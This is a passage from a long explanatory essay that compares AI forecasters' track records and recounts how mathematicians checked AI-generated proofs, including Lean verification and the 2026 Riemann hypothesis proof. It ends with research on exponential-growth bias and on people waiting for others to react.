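| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event given a 2.3 percent chance should happen about one time in 43, so one surprise doesn't refute the forecast, but four are harder to put down to chance. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together suggests that the experts' forecasts fitted the results about 65 times better. But this assumes the questions are independent, and anyone who misjudged language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong. The factor is less than four on the olympiad question alone.

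The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So the superforecasters were not simply slow to believe in new technology. Hydrogen and carbon capture need expensive plants that take years to build, which fits the sceptics' view that physical change is slow, although two technologies are a small sample.

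Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it showed no clear advantage over extending the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI examined how well 421 people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had found the survey through the social network X or the newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran it. They were mostly advocates. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

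| Measure | Starting point | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
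| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents did well on benchmarks, and their largest error there was an underestimate. They were much worse at forecasting how the world would respond. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only about $19 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

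*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has since set up. The survey's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and has long argued that AI could arrive soon, compared its forecasts and several others with events. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. He finds that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

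Most of the panel expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most. AI had already reached 40 percent a year earlier, and reached 94 percent in September.

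The AI Digest's volunteers had predicted the 2025 score on that same test almost exactly, months before Todd's panel met. The panel had newer information and better credentials, yet most of its members expected less progress over a longer period. Todd says he was wrong partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He had also not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a hard benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

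AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such a result, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

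Todd is an advocate, and his own side does well in his assessment. Most of his measures concern capability or AI companies' income. He also reports that, as he and most other forecasters expected, large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared.

The panel is still revising its views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) covers the first time the panel returned to a question from its opening survey a year earlier. Repeating questions will make it possible to see who changes their mind and whether the change improves their accuracy. Reporting the results can also cause arguments. After a February survey about when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary had made the superforecasters sound more bullish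 than its full report did.

### Amodei's 90 percent

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

As a forecast about the software industry, this was wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts it as a miss, and Keenable notes that the highest public figures for large technology companies were 25 to 30 percent. But the forecast came true in some places soon afterwards. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the code on many teams at Anthropic. Karpathy reached 80 percent that December, and in September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI produced nearly all the code on many teams elsewhere. Todd's rule of six to 18 months would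 have worked fairly well.

The share of code AI writes is also an unreliable measure of how much work it does. Suppose a programmer would have written 100 lines by hand. AI takes over half the job and uses 450 lines for it, while the programmer writes the other 50. AI has written 90 percent of the code but done half of the work. Many people who heard Amodei probably imagined that programmers would be nearly redundant once the figure reached 90 percent, but teams that have reached it release software only moderately faster. Amodei never promised that redundancy, though it made his forecast famous. He was roughly right about the capability and wrong about the date.

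Anthropic's larger prediction, that AI would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, has little time left to come true. Redwood Research gave it about a 6 percent chance.

### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed often enough for both advocates and sceptics to cite them in support of their arguments. The table gives the year by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought there was an even chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures are calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced.

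| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Even when they published *AI 2027*, neither of them considered 2027 the median, the year by which the odds reach 50 percent. The scenario followed the single year they considered most likely, which can come well before the median. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, considers 2027 the most likely year but reaches even odds only at the end of 2029. Several newspapers missed this distinction around the turn of 2026. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years,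 with superintelligence now due in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the old most likely year with a new median and attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their AI 2027 scenario with events. They estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a stage 12 months away in the scenario would take about 18 months. Scores for fixing software bugs had risen from 72 to only 74.5 percent by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The 65 percent estimate rises to 75 percent when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories.

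By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may come from their dropping some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The scenario's biggest error was predicting much more public attention to AI than surveys found. They also concede that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

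At that point Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. He gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until after October 2070. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the authors moved their forecasts much earlier. Mowshowitz records that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

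These authors publish their old numbers, and changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but the size of the November change should worry people who rely on their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues say that three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration METR later estimated. They now support the new date with several simple extrapolations, which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these rest on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they used independent evidence. The forecast moved three years because of one report, most of whose best evidence is secret, and it could move back.

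Kokotajlo's forecast date, however, hardly moved in five years, so the common complaint that human-level AI is always the same number of years away does not fit him. In November 2020 he gave even odds that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030, and in January 2026 his median for human-level AI was the end of 2030.

### What Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it as a year-by-year story, a format he used again in *AI 2027*. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024, marking 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share graded fully right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The grader also noticed that the technical predictions had done better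 than the social ones, but spent only about an hour on the evaluation and relied mostly on intuition.

On technology, Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots and models that write "notes to self" as they work through a problem, followed by systems of several models that check each other's work. He also expected the focus to shift by 2025 from making models bigger to making them work for longer before answering. He was wrong about some details. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024.

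His social forecasts were weaker. He predicted that a flood of AI propaganda and censorship would split people with different politics into separate versions of the internet by 2026. When Collier (2026) asked him about this in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he agreed that he had basically missed. He added that the effect of hidden bots is very hard to measure, so he might have been less wrong than he seemed.

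But he denies that he overestimated how far AI would spread. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and more than a billion now do. He also predicted that AI would not have raised GDP by then. Building data centres has added something to American growth, but he was right that there would be no boom. In his social predictions, he expected too much from governments and political movements and slightly underestimated how many ordinary people would use AI.

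In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions. People remember the essay because it held up, and few go back to the stories from 2021 that didn't. But 19 correct predictions are hard to explain by luck, and some were well outside the general opinion of the time. Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should count for something but not settle the matter, since *AI 2027* depends on more technological leaps than the earlier essay did.

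### Capability and social effects

Advocates have clearly had the better record on capability since 2022. People who expected fast progress came closer on the olympiad, FrontierMath and the great open problems, and when company leaders' predictions were too early, they were often off by only months. Some advocates' predictions have plainly failed, such as Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger, which lists that prediction, finds that only one of five settled forecasts came true. But it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and Keenable's list contains only misses, so neither can show how often advocates are right. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers a broader sample, grading the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. It finds that three are on track, four can't be settled yet, and one was clearly wrong,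 the prediction that freely available models would fade away.

Sceptics have made some accurate predictions about AI's social effects. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions with dates attached, which he reviews every New Year. Many were about how slowly driverless cars would arrive, and he has concluded that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. Radiologists kept their jobs, and voters did not make AI their chief concern.

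Advocates have generally been better at predicting capability and sceptics at predicting social effects, but there are exceptions. The use of AI and the money in it are social effects, and both grew faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected. Todd and Kokotajlo, both advocates, correctly forecast that the economy would look fairly normal in 2026. The two sides have mostly made the same predictions about jobs and growth so far, so the results can't favour either. Sceptics also publish fewer forecasts with dates and numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the change will take decades might be right, but nobody will be able to check it for a long time.

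Forecasters can also build a good record easily by predicting that little will change. Suppose society has a 5 percent chance each year of an upheaval. Someone who says "not this year" every year has about a 60 percent chance of being right ten years in a row, but will be wrong in the year of the upheaval, when the prediction matters most. In the 2022 tournament, assuming no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

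Short-term accuracy has so far been little guide to who is right in the long run. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as those who expected them later. In the tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with how much danger a person saw in the coming century. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

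## How mathematicians responded once claims could be checked

Outsiders can rarely check what an AI company says about its own progress. Mathematics is an exception because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who publishes it. OpenAI made sweeping claims about mathematics in two successive autumns. Mathematicians refuted the first within days, but most of the second has held up.

### October 2025: solutions that already existed

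The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists many of them on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, restated this as a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

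Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff apologised.

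The Decoder thought the incident made OpenAI look careless, which was fair. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, also took it as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. That was a weaker inference, since an executive's failure to check a claim shows little about what the next model will do.

Weil was wrong only in claiming that the proofs were new, and a computer that checks logic would not have caught that. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made the same mistake that Christmas. They announced that AI had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user of Bloom's site found that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. On 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that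 a Google DeepMind team then examined 700 conjectures marked open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

Expert assessments of AI's mathematical ability soon went out of date. Alberto recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that in January Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto judged that AI could solve problems at about contest level. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. OpenAI published comments from nine leading mathematicians alongside the proof. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

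Some sceptics accepted the proof but disputed what it showed. In *But Dumbo could already fly?* (The Intrinsic Perspective), Erik Hoel pointed out that a mathematician had reproduced the result with a publicly available model. He argued that the proof was therefore poor evidence that the unreleased model was better, and that OpenAI had probably tried many problems before solving one.

### What a Lean proof certifies

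Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena Project blog, has promoted computer-checked proofs since he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details. In a post that skybrian excerpts, he wrote that his first question about the unit-distance result was whether anyone had put it into Lean, which nobody had yet done.

To formalise a proof in Lean, someone rewrites it as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the code or whether anyone understands it.

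The kernel can itself have bugs. One briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Authors can also leave gaps by using the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, though it is easy to search for.

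Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept this worthless proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls this the step where an error makes no noise. A person has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is far less work than reading the proof, especially when the definitions come from Lean's shared library.

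A related gap emerged after OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, in September 2026. In a study published on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, so people reading the paper were not studying the argument that Lean had certified. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

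Experts can also disagree about what a formal statement amounts to, and running the code again would not settle that. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. This is one half of a Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code matched that half, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes this weak form of existence unless the solver also establishes further properties. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote that description,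 seem more favourable. Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone".

### October 2026: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*). The most celebrated result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. The full hypothesis rules out zeros whose real part is above 1/2. OpenAI's model ruled out those above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a region that grew ever thinner. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the result (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

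The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. It also revised 14 others. One of the withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error that ruined its central argument, and the other two relied on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, and Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first, given how sceptical mathematicians were. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked through 30 papers in his own area and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

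The three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate, because nobody could have read the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Counts of the checkable proofs vary because OpenAI has kept adding Lean proofs and because some sources count papers while others count results. The Economist found code with 127 papers at release, or 18 percent, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative said about half of the results lacked full verification. By late November the project's own page put the share at about 42 percent of the main results, and the Xena Project put it at about 45 percent of the papers. By any of these counts, a large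 part of the release still depended on human readers.

Mathematicians have been willing to believe results they do not yet understand when the proofs come with Lean code. In November a start-up used Claude to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) said in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that he had not understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had already read it. He was satisfied, awestruck, tired, and disappointed that humans had not proved it first.

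People misreported the result despite the certificate. Pedro Domingos, the computer scientist who had dismissed AI coding tools in January, told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, and Aaronson had already thought that kind did not exist. Domingos later posted a partial correction.

### Objections that Lean cannot answer

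Once a computer had confirmed a result, critics had no reason to argue that it was false, so they focused on other complaints. Many mathematicians had held these views for some time. In June, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze had endorsed a declaration on AI, saying that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics".

The October papers were poor by that standard. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked since about 2009. Moshkovitz spent weeks deciphering it with colleagues and an AI model, then lectured on it for three hours without reaching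 the last part of the argument. Experts are writing clearer versions, so the complaint about readability may fade, but it is not certain who will rewrite hundreds of papers at once.

The question of credit is a harder version of the one Bloom raised in 2025. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says that a proof OpenAI released in August reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it, and another mathematician made a similar complaint about a second proof. mvidmar notes that they found this by reading. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The October papers may be somewhat better. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought other people got more credit in the ones he looked at.

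Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model produced 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, so it made worthwhile progress on roughly one in eleven. The failures would show which areas it is good at and whether it fails on problems experts consider easy. Several mathematicians also suspect the model itself came up with some of the questions, because they are so specific. Selection can make a model look more capable than it is, though it doesn't affect whether any particular proof is correct.

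The companies' conduct drew the angriest responses. More than 8,000 people signed a statement accusing OpenAI of rushing out its Navier–Stokes result without a proper write-up or citations. Mathematicians then formed an advisory group, which asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI said the group's advice had informed the October release. Woit says in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI completely ignored the advice and "carpet-bombed" the field to collect as many famous problems as possible. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

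Aaronson had predicted that some people would keep insisting that none of the results were real. Woit doubts some of the proofs, including some that Lean has supposedly verified. But most of these critics object to the release partly because they think many of the results are real and important.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that by the next day two independent groups had checked the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even the weaker October result in his lifetime, and that the new one was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

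The result also weakened the objection about selection, because nobody could say that a company had found an obscure problem that happened to suit its model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Mowshowitz, records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of the view that AI endangers humanity, called the proof the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. But Alpöge had chosen the approach, so the proof is not evidence that Claude could have done it alone. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

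The complaints were mostly about what Alpöge had left out. He admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who told the New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true, and that this proof did not explain that at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports his comment alongside a milder response from Terence Tao, who said the proof would take time to digest but that there was at least a human author to consult.

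Radziwiłł's complaint was fair that week but may not stay fair. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in one version. A few leading mathematicians were also starting to understand the argument.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a different proof when he released an unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge. He had avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without crediting him. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, wrote its rules before these events and has not decided what to do. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president as saying that conversations are continuing.

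### How far the case carries over

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without trusting Anthropic, because they had agreed on the question long before and anyone with enough computing power could run the check. By contrast, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, published the same month, had to take most of its best evidence on trust. Most claims about AI in medicine, law or management are closer to METR's assessment than to a proof that can be checked in Lean.

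Some fields come close to mathematics in how well claims can be checked. Engineers use formal verification to check chip designs, and French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. But somebody first has to write down exactly what the program should do. For the benefits software, that means turning the law into precise rules, and if someone gets a rule wrong, a verified program will still apply it. Experimental scientists check claims with experiments, which can take years and may give unclear results.

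Whether AI's skill at mathematics will carry over to other work is a separate question. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. That is plausible for narrow tasks such as making code run faster. The mathematical results also helped persuade the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect faster progress. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Aaronson wrote, in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), that the week felt like the start of a singularity, and he hoped it would "merely" be one for hard maths problems.

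Even a proven result can have little practical effect. One of the October papers greatly reduced the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply very large matrices, an operation that accounts for much of the world's computing. With the previous best method, the number of steps grew roughly as the 2.37th power of the matrix's size. The new method lowers the exponent to 2.25, but nobody has yet found a realistic case in which it is faster.

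## How each side explains the other's error

People who fail to persuade each other often turn to explaining why the other side is mistaken. Advocates say that sceptics can't think in exponentials, wait for others to react, or fear for their jobs. Sceptics say that advocates mix mostly with people who agree with them, and that dramatic predictions attract money and allies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives blunt examples from the related argument over whether AI will be good or bad. Geoffrey Hinton put that disagreement down to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen divided the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the optimists' enthusiasm to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

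The cause of a belief doesn't show whether the belief is false. A passenger's certainty that the plane will crash may come entirely from nerves. Other passengers can then ignore the prediction, but they have learned nothing about the plane. If a mechanic finds a crack in the wing, the passenger's nerves no longer matter. In the same way, showing that an advocate believes in rapid change for bad reasons removes one piece of evidence for it without adding any against it. Explaining why someone holds a belief is therefore most useful where people have to rely on that person's judgement, and nearly useless where they can check the argument themselves.

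### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose from 3 to 148 in five years, and asked what it would be five years later. If the pattern continued, it would reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

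In Wagenaar's formula for the error, people expect a quantity that grows as e^(*bx*) to grow roughly as e^(*βbx*), where *β* is the share of the growth rate they take into account. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a typical *β* of less than 0.2. At 0.2, people expect five doublings to have the effect of one. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it grows 32-fold in just under three years, but someone with a *β* of 0.2 would expect it only to double.

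Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more. But the bias has turned up in other experiments. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. Students who read that cases grew by 26 percent a day gave a median answer of 15,000, and 90 percent of them guessed too low. Among students who read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, the median was 256,000 and 67 percent guessed too low.

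When cases doubled more slowly, every eight days, the second group's median guess was 15,000, slightly above the correct figure of about 13,000. So the error depends a good deal on how the growth is described, and METR describes its trend in doubling times, the easier form. Knowing about the bias didn't keep the students from making the error, however. More than 80 percent of both groups thought most other participants had guessed too low.

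How growth is charted also affects how much people underestimate it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found less bias on logarithmic scales and among people who knew more mathematics. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study from the coronavirus pandemic, also found the largest underestimates on ordinary scales, while some guesses from logarithmic charts were close to the target. Programmers and forecasters who argue over METR's chart know more mathematics than most people and often see it on a logarithmic scale, so the bias should be weaker among them than in the public, though none of these experiments tested them.

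The best evidence that the bias affects people's views on policy comes from March 2020. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans, run while cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. If they are right, the error depended on whom people trusted as well as on their arithmetic.

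The other two experiments tried to correct the mistake. In one, a three-sentence warning about exponential growth made participants' guesses more accurate. In the other, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Some first estimated the number for every third day, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who predicted only the final number. Both corrections also increased support for social distancing.

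Advocates apply these findings to AI by analogy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to campaign about AI risk, argues that people dismiss *AI 2027* as unrealistic because they lack an intuitive sense of the growth it describes. The blog essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares AI with the coronavirus, but acknowledges that continued growth is less certain for AI. The essay also shows how easily forecasts can overestimate exponential growth. It says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, rounds this to twice a year, and concludes that the length will grow by a factor of a million in a decade. At seven months per doubling, the factor would be about 145,000.

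None of these works tests whether sceptics about AI are worse at extrapolating than advocates. Researchers could easily test this by giving both groups the same series of numbers with no mention of AI. Until somebody does, there are good reasons to doubt that the bias explains much of the expert disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing quickly and base their doubts on what happens afterwards. Others doubt that the growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. The time horizons reported since then make that conclusion look wrong, but it did not come from a failure to understand exponentials.

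Most real-world exponential growth eventually slows, so guessing low can be a sensible habit. It might have helped the American historian Henry Adams avoid an overestimate. As Fisher and Severini recount, he noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Waiting for others to react

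*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a psychology experiment to explain why so few people were preparing for advanced AI. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded to the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, 10 percent did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when they began to cough.

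If the three students in each group had acted independently, each with the same 75 percent chance of responding as a student alone, at least one would have responded in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups had a student who responded. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be luck. Psychologists usually explain this as *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people hide their own worry, see everyone else looking calm, and conclude that nobody else is worried.

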